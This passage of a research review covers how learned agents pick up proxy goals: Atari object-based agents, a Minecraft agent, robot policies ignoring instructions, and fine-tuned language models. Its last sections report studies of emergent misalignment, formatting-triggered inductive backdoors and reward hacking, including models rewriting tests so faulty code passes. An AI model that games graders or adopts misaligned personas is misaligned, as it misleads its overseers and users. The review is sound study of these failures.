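The agent with the most explicit concepts depended most on the enemy and lost every point when the enemy froze. The agents with masked images could still see the enemy's paddle, yet they did much better. The results for three of the masks are uncertain because each comes from only three training runs. With white boxes, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 20.

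The OCCAM paper attributes the difference to which features are easiest to extract, citing Hermann and colleagues. An image network combines information from neighbouring pixels first. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, so it is often nearby, while the enemy is on the other side of the screen. In a list, the ball's height and the enemy's height are each a single number, and neither is closer to the agent than the other. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agent trained on full pixels also used an image network and still did badly, even though Pong has little background for a mask to remove.

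Masks can also create a new shortcut by removing something the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, and OCCAM's masks hide the river. The masked agents scored about as well as the pixel-trained agent in the ordinary game, apparently because they had memorized the river's course. When the researchers straightened the river, the masked agents' scores fell from about 8,000 points to under 3,000, while the pixel-trained agent's score fell from 7,800 to 6,700.

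Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, investigate another feature of the format, the coordinates. Object lists usually give positions on the screen, but an agent mostly needs to know where things are relative to itself. The researchers therefore choose an anchor, usually the player's character, and replace each object's position **p** with

**p** − **p**<sub>anchor</sub>.

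Suppose the player is at (1, 0), meaning row 1, column 0, and a cauldron worth collecting is at (1, 5). In another scene, the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9). The screen positions differ, but the relative position is (0, 5) in both scenes, so the agent only has to learn what to do once. The method treats velocities the same way.

They trained agents on 13 Atari games with two kinds of network. One was a plain multilayer network that takes the list as input in the form of a fixed row of numbers. The other was a transformer that treats the list as a set, so the order of the objects doesn't matter. The next table shows the share of performance each agent lost after three kinds of change, without further training.

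| Input and network | Whole scene shifted | List reordered | HackAtari change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, image network | 88% | Not applicable | 7% |
| Screen positions, plain network | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Relative positions, plain network | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 50% | About 0% | 30% |
| Relative positions, transformer | About 1% | About 0% | 4% |

The plain network failed when the list was reordered, even though the scene was unchanged and each entry still included its object's type. If the ball is always third in the list during training, the network can learn to use whatever numbers come third and ignore the label "ball". An agent given only named concepts can therefore rely on a feature unrelated to them, such as list position. This undermines the idea that its proxies must be rules about nameable things.

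The percentages in the last column are not comparable with the earlier HackAtari results, against which pixels look surprisingly good. Derstroff and colleagues used one change per game in ten games and measured losses from the lowest possible score, while the earlier study measured them from the score of random play. Within the table, object lists with screen positions were clearly less robust to these changes than pixels, and relative positions removed the disadvantage.

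Relative positions also made the games easier to learn. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, the transformer scored 0.54 with screen positions and 1.10 with relative ones. The pixel-trained agent scored 0.69.

A simple chasing game shows how much the choice of anchor matters. The agent had to catch a moving target among five distractors that differed from the target only in their label. It made 22.4 catches in 500 steps when everything was described relative to the agent, 20.7 when everything was relative to the target, 1.4 with a fixed landmark as the anchor, and 1.8 with screen positions. The landmark version contains essentially the same information as the agent-centred version, since subtracting one object's position from another's gives the distance between them, but the network had to do more work to extract it.

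This supports the second step of the argument for concept-level proxies, that a learner favours features it can easily extract. But it complicates the third step, that a semantic representation makes concepts easy to extract. A list of objects does this only for some concepts, such as the height of a paddle. The network still has to work out others, such as whether the ball is above or below the agent's paddle. The designer's choice of format therefore influences which concept becomes the proxy.

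### Stability, transfer and detection

The dependence on the enemy in Pong appeared with several training methods and with both pixels and object lists, so concept-level input was neither necessary to produce it nor enough to prevent it. IMPALA and the agents with masked images largely avoided this dependence, which suggests that the network and the format of the input matter more than whether the input consists of concepts. Most of these studies used three to five random seeds, too few to find rare outliers like those among the maze agents. They also didn't retrain the agents on the changed games, so they don't show whether the dependence would persist after further training.

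*JAXtari* reports that agents find the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist whether they train on the original games or the rebuilt ones. The shortcuts are therefore unlikely to be caused by quirks in the original software. This is unsurprising in Kangaroo, since the rebuilt game is meant to reproduce the reward that causes the shortcut.

Object-based agents kept playing well when colours changed, as the argument's fifth step predicts, but their behaviour often broke down when objects moved differently or started somewhere else. For example, a rule based on the enemy's paddle can work whatever the paddle looks like, yet be useless once the paddle stops following the ball. How far a cue transfers therefore depends on whether the correlation behind it still holds, as well as on how reliably the agent recognises the object.

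Concepts helped most with detection, but only when combined with the decision tree. The agent with a plain object list, which the OCCAM researchers used as a comparison, also received named concepts, but its perfect score in ordinary Pong did not reveal that it depended on the enemy. The problem was visible in SCoBots because their trees used explicit relations that a person could read, such as the distance between the paddles. When Delfosse and colleagues removed these relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while agents that kept their neural networks did noticeably worse in only one. A network can calculate the distance from two positions, but a person cannot see that calculation by reading the network.

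The researchers formed a hypothesis by reading the tree and confirmed it by hiding the enemy. They could then run the same test on pixel-trained agents, whose dependence on the enemy had gone unnoticed even though the game is one of the most familiar in the field. An interpretable agent can therefore help researchers find proxies in agents that are harder to interpret, provided both learn the same proxies.

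### What perfect object extraction leaves untested

Reading objects from a game's memory avoids the mistakes a vision system would make. Delfosse and colleagues simulated such mistakes by hiding each object 5% of the time and adding random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to its position. Only the agents playing Kangaroo learned noticeably worse.

Random errors, however, are the easy case because they carry no information about reward. Real detectors make systematic errors, such as missing a ball against a bright background or confusing two objects that often appear together. If such errors correlated with reward in training, an agent could learn to rely on them, and its proxy would then be a detector flaw labeled as an object.

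Designers also choose which objects and properties go into the list. That choice largely guarantees that a SCoBot's proxy will have a name, so the Pong result can't show that an agent would settle on nameable concepts if its representation also contained textures, camera traces and other features without names. The list can also omit things that matter, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where it contains the ghosts but not the maze walls. Delfosse and colleagues leave the representation of mazes to future work.

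## Game and robot agents built on pretrained vision

Unlike an agent that reads objects from a game's memory, an agent with pretrained vision can mistake one object for another. When it heads for the wrong object, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have failed to recognise the right object. Minecraft agents and robots that follow written instructions both make errors of this kind.

### A villager and a cow in Minecraft

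VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent that plays the building game Minecraft from screen images. Its developers first trained it to imitate 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The first step is to gather wood, so VPT starts each game by going to the nearest tree and attacking the trunk.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, looked for something else that VPT would attack. Vision models often recognise objects by incidental features, so they tried villagers in brown clothes standing under green leaves. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked them but stopped after they ran away. The researchers then fenced in a villager with four invisible blocks and placed leaves and logs above it. VPT punched this villager to death, which takes about 20 punches, in roughly 30% of episodes.

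Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but they also say that VPT mistook the villager for a tree, which is a different explanation. VPT may have learned to attack brown things under leaves, including trunks, or it may have been pursuing wood and misidentified the villager as a trunk. Its persistence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since breaking a log also takes sustained punching. In about 100 trials with two such villagers, one on each side, VPT usually attacked one of them but several times ran past both towards trees further away. That fits the second explanation slightly better, because it suggests that real trees could still attract it more than the villagers did.

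The scene was also contrived, as the researchers acknowledge. They had searched for a situation that would fool the agent and then stopped the villager from leaving, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how often the agent would be fooled in ordinary play.

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) turned VPT into an agent that accepts a goal as a short video or a line of text. It used MineCLIP, a network trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts, to convert each clip or phrase into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Clips and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings. To make training data, the researchers picked moments in recorded games and treated the 16 frames before each one as the goal the player had been pursuing. The agent then learned to predict the player's actions from that goal.

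If the goal is a clip of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. Lifshitz and colleagues list this kind of overgeneralization among the agent's most common mistakes and relate it to goal misgeneralization. They believe STEVE-1's broad generalization probably comes from the MineCLIP embeddings, and note that it helps when the exact object isn't available. They don't report how often the cow error occurs.

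"Punch an animal" is a broader version of "punch a cow", just as "red object" is a broader version of "red square". But MineCLIP only supplies STEVE-1's goal, and the agent processes the game's images with VPT's vision network. The embedding may have represented the cow mainly as an animal, or the agent may have failed to tell one animal from another. More training data reduced such errors. When told to look up and punch a tree, a version trained on less data punched the air, while a version trained on more data walked to a tree first.

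Both agents are old by now. Jucys and colleagues chose VPT partly because outside researchers could not study more advanced agents, such as SIMA.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language model is a network pretrained on images and text that can, for example, answer questions about a picture. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, uses such a network to control a robot. Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", it outputs arm movements. In many VLAs, including π0 (pi-zero), a separate network called the action expert takes the vision-language model's activations as input and generates the movements.

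Most of these policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, but the same ambiguity can still arise. If the milk is in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for the milk" and "reach for that place" predict the same movements. However, imitation training scores each movement by its similarity to the recording, regardless of the outcome, so there is less reason to expect the resulting policy to pursue outcomes than if it had been trained on reward.

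In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several VLAs on INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks. They recorded separately whether the gripper approached the right object, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot finished the task. The table gives the results for a π0 model fine-tuned on recordings of the same kind of robot. A commonsense instruction describes an object indirectly, and a distractor is an object irrelevant to the task.

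| Tasks | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Distractors | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Commonsense instructions | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Commonsense instructions and distractors | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

The arm usually reached the right object but then often failed to pick it up or put it down correctly. Fang and colleagues call reaching the object "intention", but their measure records only whether the gripper came within 5 centimetres of it at any moment. The original scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so a robot that ignored the instruction could also score close to 100%. The tasks with distractors are more informative because the robot could choose the wrong object.

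### An orange beside the orange juice

The average for distractors includes one extreme case. In five of the six tasks, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object at least 97% of the time. In the sixth, which was to put a box of orange juice on a plate, it approached the juice in 87.5% of episodes without distractors. With an orange nearby, it approached the juice in 1.4% of episodes, never grasped it, and moved some other object in 77.8%. The other VLAs moved a wrong object in at least half of their episodes.

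This looks like a confusion between concepts, because other distractors had little effect and the orange differs from them in sharing a word with "orange juice". The robot seems to have responded to "orange" and not to the whole phrase. Colour may also have contributed, since "orange" names both a fruit and a colour. Researchers could check this by replacing the fruit with an orange-coloured ball.

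A second case depends less on colour. When the instruction referred to the carrot as the "rabbit's favorite vegetables", the robot approached the carrot in 87.5% of episodes. With a toy rabbit in the scene, that rate fell to 33.3%, and the robot moved a wrong object in 51.4% of episodes, up from 2.8%. When the instruction named the carrot, distractors caused no such errors.

The wrong-object measure counts any object other than the one the robot was supposed to move, so the published rates don't confirm that the robot went for the orange or the toy rabbit, though they are the obvious candidates. Accidental knocks are an unlikely explanation, because in the other five tasks with distractors the robot moved a wrong object in at most 3% of episodes.

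PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, answered correctly on the rabbit example when Fang and colleagues tested it before any robot training. They conclude that robot training disrupts abilities the original model had. But answering a question about a picture is easier than directing an arm, so the ability may have survived robot training without controlling the robot's movements.

### When the scene gives the task away

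Robot recordings offer an easy way to ignore instructions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, point out that a single recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction. They split the policy with Bayes' rule, where *a* is the action, *v* the camera images and *ℓ* the instruction:

*p*(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *v*) × *p*(*ℓ* | *v*, *a*)

The first factor on the right is what the robot usually does in such a scene, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose in one scene the first factor is 0.99 for reaching for the soup and 0.01 for reaching for the butter. The instruction "pick up the butter" would then have to fit reaching for the butter 99 times better than reaching for the soup just to make the two actions equally likely.

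Some training sets make the instruction almost redundant. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model given no instructions in training or testing succeeded in 44.6% of episodes across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark breaks this link with two tests. One swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, and the other keeps the scene but asks for a different object. Xu and colleagues found that π0 and another VLA, OpenVLA, had a 0% success rate in both tests. A newer model, π0.5, averaged 11%.

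Their remedy, APT, first trains the action expert on images and movements alone, with the vision-language model frozen, and then introduces instructions. This raised average success to 19%, or 27% when the vision-language model also continued to learn. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later compared APT with π0.5 in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. APT reached the requested object more often when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%), but less often when the objects had moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

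### The milk's usual place

A success rate doesn't measure what a robot did when it failed, so Zhang and colleagues recorded where each of six VLAs first closed its gripper. Together, the two LIBERO-PRO tests can distinguish the three explanations in the table.

| What guides the arm | Destination after objects swap places | Destination after a different request in the same scene |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Place of the scene's original task | Place of the scene's original task |
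| A remembered place for the named object | That object's place in training | Newly requested object's place in training |
| The named object itself | That object's new position | Newly requested object's current position |

After the swap, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where another object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. When the request changed, three models still went to the location from the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a related model, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

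The second group had therefore learned a proxy that can be named, such as "the milk's usual place". It resembles the end of the level in CoinRun, which was the coin's usual place. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports similar reliance on scenes in tests where the instruction is feasible but doesn't match the scene's usual task. Zhang and colleagues report that on a benchmark of this type, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the right object in only 17.7% of episodes.

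Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network reads information from another, to find out whether the models could still locate the objects. In PaliGemma, the part that processes an object's name reads mainly from the image region where the object is, and follows the object when it moves. The same was true of π0.5. When a wine bottle moved, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0, attention did not follow the object, and this ability was already missing after general robot training, before the model learned the test tasks. Starting from a pretrained vision-language model therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished agent keeps that model's concepts.

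In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert by two routes. The action expert can read the instruction directly, or indirectly by reading image regions that have already read the object's name. The researchers blocked one route at a time in scenes where the object had moved. They used a stricter count than before, excluding grasps at places that another task had used in training.

| Version of π0.5 | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
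|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Indirect route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The model's information about the object's location did guide the arm, but the direct route usually sent the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked, so its ordinary performance would not have revealed the conflict.

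Zhang and colleagues then corrected the model's output without retraining it. π0.5 turns random numbers into a sequence of movements through many small adjustments. Let *v* now stand for one adjustment, *v*<sub>g</sub> for the part of it that disappears when the image can't read the object's name, and *v*<sub>d</sub> for the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The researchers replaced *v* with

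*v* + 5*v*<sub>g</sub> − *v*<sub>d</sub>.

On one set of tasks with moved objects, this correction raised the rate at which the robot reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6% of episodes, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. The corrected model reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 attempts, and the unmodified model in none.

This result bears on the question the Minecraft villager left open. Shah and colleagues require that a misgeneralizing agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. The robot's arm went to the wrong place with both the milk and a bottle of barbecue sauce, but the two failures seem to have different causes. π0.5 was capable of the milk task, since the correction worked without adding new knowledge. It probably failed to recognise the sauce, since its attention showed little preference for the sauce when the instruction named it, and the correction didn't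 help.

The milk example also shows that a semantic representation doesn't determine which concept controls behaviour. π0.5 represented the object's position, but its behaviour mostly depended on a remembered location.

### The same demonstrations with a different model

If perception determines the proxy, agents that learn from the same demonstrations with different pretrained networks should make different mistakes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* comes closest to testing this. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so the angle revealed the task as reliably as the instruction did. They then swapped the angles and counted it as a shortcut if a robot attempted the task that matched the angle instead of the instruction. In a second simulated experiment, the background colour revealed the task.

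The next table gives shortcut rates averaged over three random seeds. SmolVLA is a small VLA whose action expert was pretrained on other robot data.

| Model | Camera angle | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 17% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% | 100% |
| π0 | 99% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The same demonstrations produced very different policies. Part of the difference comes from the action expert, as the first two rows show. The 17% and 45% figures varied so much between seeds that the gap between them may be due to chance.

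Gerigk and colleagues also tried two other vision-language models in SmolVLA for the camera-angle test. The PaliGemma version was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the models compared, but the version using it also had a high shortcut rate, so a better vision-language model is not necessarily a safer basis for a robot. However, each replacement changed the model's vision, language processing and size together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of vision.

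To see how the shortcut arises, the researchers compared the activations *h* behind the robot's first movement with two reference points from training. One, *c*<sub>task</sub>, is the average for the instructed task, and the other, *c*<sub>cue</sub>, is the average for the task that matches the camera angle. Their measure is

(‖*h* − *c*<sub>task</sub>‖ − ‖*h* − *c*<sub>cue</sub>‖) / ‖*c*<sub>task</sub> − *c*<sub>cue</sub>‖.

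A positive value means the activations are closer to those for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, this measure correlated strongly with the shortcut rate (rank correlation of 0.83). In the three models examined layer by layer, images pushed the activations towards the wrong task in the early layers. The models differed in whether later layers used the instruction to correct this.

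Some of these cues can be named but don't belong to any object the robot handles. In a real-robot experiment, Gerigk and colleagues paired a green cup with one side of the table and a purple cup with the other. Cup colour alone led to shortcut rates of 0% in SmolVLA and 17.5% in the version with the older vision-language model. When a blue towel in the background also accompanied the purple cup, the rates rose to 27.5% and 100%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so these are examples and not reliable averages.

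*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf. In the demonstrations, a white background usually accompanied horizontal pulling. The robot then often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data. The rule "pull horizontally when the background is white" is easy to state, but it describes a cue rather than a goal, because the robot wasn't trying to reach anything white. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) identifies lighting as another such cue.

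A model can stop relying on a shortcut even when its features still contain the information behind it. Gerigk and colleagues added a training objective that kept changing how the visual features encoded the task, which made the instruction a more reliable cue than those features. In π0, the shortcut rate for camera angles fell from 99% to 0%, and success with exchanged angles rose from 0% to 48%. After this training, linear probes could still identify the task from the image features. The method was less reliable with π0.5, where the shortcut rate remained about 90% for one of three seeds.

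### An experiment that swaps only the encoder

A cleaner test would be to train agents on CoinRun or a similar game, changing only the encoder, and measure which proxy each agent learns. No such study seems to have been published. Srivastava and colleagues compared agents with different encoders, but they measured the agents' success when appearances changed, not what the agents pursued when they failed.

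A study of image classifiers suggests that the result isn't obvious in advance. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained simple classifiers on seven frozen visual representations, using pictures in which an added texture helped predict the label. When texture and object conflicted, the classifiers followed the texture 4.9% of the time if it had been a poor predictor in training, and 85.5% of the time if it had been almost perfect. Pretrained features therefore did not stop a classifier from relying on a low-level pattern instead of an object.

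The missing experiment would give every agent the same levels, reward, learning method and policy network, and vary only the vision encoder. One group would train its encoder from scratch on pixels. A second would use a frozen CLIP encoder, trained on captioned images, and a third a frozen DINO encoder, trained on images without captions. A fourth would use a frozen network with random weights as a control. A fifth could keep training CLIP along with the policy, since π0 appears to have lost its ability to follow named objects through this kind of continued training.

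The researchers would first have to check that the groups play ordinary levels equally well. CLIP and DINO learned mostly from photographs, so they might miss small game graphics, and an agent that can't see a coin will ignore it whatever its goal. The researchers would then move the coin and count capability failures separately from misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues did. They would also need a control agent that ignores coins, because Armstrong and colleagues found that agents collect many coins in passing.

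CoinRun alone would not be enough, because agents can learn to move right without any visual concept. A better encoder might lead more agents to learn about the coin without changing how the others behave. Brown and Young's mazes offer more possible proxies, because each object has both a colour and a shape. Researchers could give agents with each encoder the same pairs of objects, then compare which features dominate, how well one set of scores predicts new choices, and whether the preferences persist when lighting and texture change.

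With 100 agents per encoder, each with a different random seed, the standard error of the share that learns a given proxy is at most 5 percentage points. The experiment could therefore reliably detect differences of about 20 points between two encoders. Before training, the researchers could also measure how easily "coin", "wall", "red" and "cross" can be decoded from each encoder's output, and use that to predict which proxies the agents will learn.

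If semantic perception produces more goal-like proxies, short descriptions should predict the CLIP agents' choices under more kinds of change than they do for the pixel-trained agents. If all the encoders lead to the same proxies, the training levels and available actions probably matter more than the encoder.

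## Fine-tuned language models that learn a broad concept from narrow data

Language models represent many concepts before fine-tuning, so experiments on them test stability and transfer where semantic representations are strongest. Comparison with game and robot agents is limited, partly because language models read text and so have no pixel-trained versions to compare them with. Most of the experiments also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers without scoring their consequences. As with robots that imitate recordings, this gives less reason to expect the model to pursue outcomes.

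Researchers usually choose bad examples on purpose to see how far the bad behaviour spreads. A model trained on insecure code might learn only to write insecure code, or it might learn something broader that fits the same examples, such as being malicious.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in 2025, and a version of their work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

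Two control datasets did not have this effect in the original tests. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers but with users requesting them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the effect depends on what an answer implies about the assistant, because secretly adding security flaws to someone's program suggests malice in a way that supplying them on request doesn't.

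To measure the effect, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

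Some models are far more susceptible than others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models once on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate of a misbehaviour, their score is

(*r*<sub>after</sub> − *r*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>before</sub>),

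so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It had no clear relationship to size. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.079. If rich concepts were enough to make a narrow lesson spread, we would expect larger models to be more susceptible, although size is only a rough guide to how rich a model's concepts are. The two extreme scores are also hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

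Some of the misbehaviour may come from damage to earlier safety training rather than from learning a new concept. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) favours this explanation. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. It still gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet-related material, so a rate of 6% is weak evidence of learned malice. The measured rate also depends on the judge and threshold, and it ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues varied them on one fixed set of answers.

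### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues compared a general solution, where the model misbehaves on every topic, with a narrow one, where it misbehaves only on the topic of its training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the general solution was much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability. According to Reddy, Abbas and colleagues in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), it also had a lower loss (training error) and more influence on how the model handles the kind of text it saw in pretraining.

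This is the closest evidence that concept-level solutions are more stable. But "gives bad medical advice" is as much a concept as "gives bad advice", so the comparison is between a narrow concept and a broad one. The evidence supports the simplicity argument, that a goal with fewer restrictions is easier to learn, more directly than it supports an advantage of concepts over unnamed features. In Marty and colleagues' formula, a model that already represents malicious speakers needs few extra bits to describe "be malicious", and needs more to add "only about medicine".

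Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell, hoping to find a run that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better on other topics. The largest improvement they found shrank as they added test questions, and no run stood out. This doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare, because all the runs may have ended up at much the same solution.

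Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning draws on a concept the model already has. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer stayed the same, the difference in the model's activations reflected how the speaker was described. These differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects.

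Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding those directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the finished model may have had other ways to express it.

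Nadaf found no flat direction along which the weights could move towards the general solution without disturbing anything else. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the directions associated with the persona as along random ones. The general solution may instead be easy to reach because small changes along the persona directions have large effects on behaviour, much as amplifying a feature did in Hermann and colleagues' classifiers.

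Other studies suggest that misaligned models share internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three separately fine-tuned models shared three of their five most important attention heads, the components that move information between words. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single internal feature. When they searched a million web documents for text related to such features, they found stories about villains and domination.

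Reddy and colleagues studied two models already fine-tuned on insecure code. They measured how closely the weight changes that each code example would cause in training matched those from the model's own harmful answers on other topics. The link between insecure code and general harm was strong in a Mistral model, where a randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a secure one 86.5% of the time. It was slight in a Qwen model, where the figure was 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance.

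The role of implied malice is less certain. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned. With the educational version of the same code, 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned, so the original contrast between the two datasets did not appear.

### A character inferred from harmless facts

Each training example can be harmless on its own. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer fits many people, but together they identify Hitler. The researchers also included 3,000 ordinary examples in the training data, and requested a distinctive answer format only in the 90 biographical questions.

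As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved well when given ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked for the distinctive format, it acted as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. When they repeated the experiment, models given the formatted prompts said their name was Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

A model without the concept of Hitler could have memorised the 90 answers, but nothing would have led it to adopt his views. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that semantic representations can make a learned behaviour transfer further. It also shows that this transfer has limits, since the model took on Hitler's character only in response to formatting unrelated to him.

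### Misbehaviour that spreads from reward hacking

The models in MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) are closer to the agents in earlier experiments because they were trained with reinforcement learning. They learned to reward hack, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how the task is graded. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests so that a faulty program passes. The models went on to misbehave in other ways.

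The reward favoured the hacking, so the hacking itself is not goal misgeneralization, but the models generalised from it to wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), suggests that such models learn to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. "Satisfy the grader" would then be a concept-level proxy that applies to any graded task. A broad change of character could also explain the wider misbehaviour, and the two explanations predict different behaviour when nobody is grading.

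MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the wider misalignment depended on how the training prompt described the hacking. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, which gives it less reason to conclude that the assistant is bad. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%. The result, which came from training with reward, supports the idea that models learn partly from what an action implies about them.

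Safety training was less successful. It stopped the models from misbehaving in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

### Misalignment that depends on context

The difference between chat and agent tests is an example of conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its training data. The first experiment also showed this, with misaligned answers rising from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

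Dubiński and colleagues studied the effect of mixing bad training data with good. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

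Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat produced the same pattern. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

Marty and colleagues' formula suggests why. When all the training examples are bad, "always be malicious" fits them as well as any narrower rule and is shorter. Adding good examples makes that rule fit the data worse, so the model does better by learning when to be malicious. But the data don't determine which condition it learns. It might misbehave only when a user asks for code, or whenever anything looks like code.

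Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in *ContextLift* by changing the good examples. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad medical advice and added ordinary requests with good answers. In one version, half of the added examples kept their original request and good answer but also included a sentence copied from the medical data, usually about the user's situation. The next table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

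| Training data | Standard questions | The same after a medical sentence | Requests for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 34.4% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
| With ordinary good examples | 5.6% | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| With copied sentences in some good examples | 6.0% | 12.8% | 98.6% |

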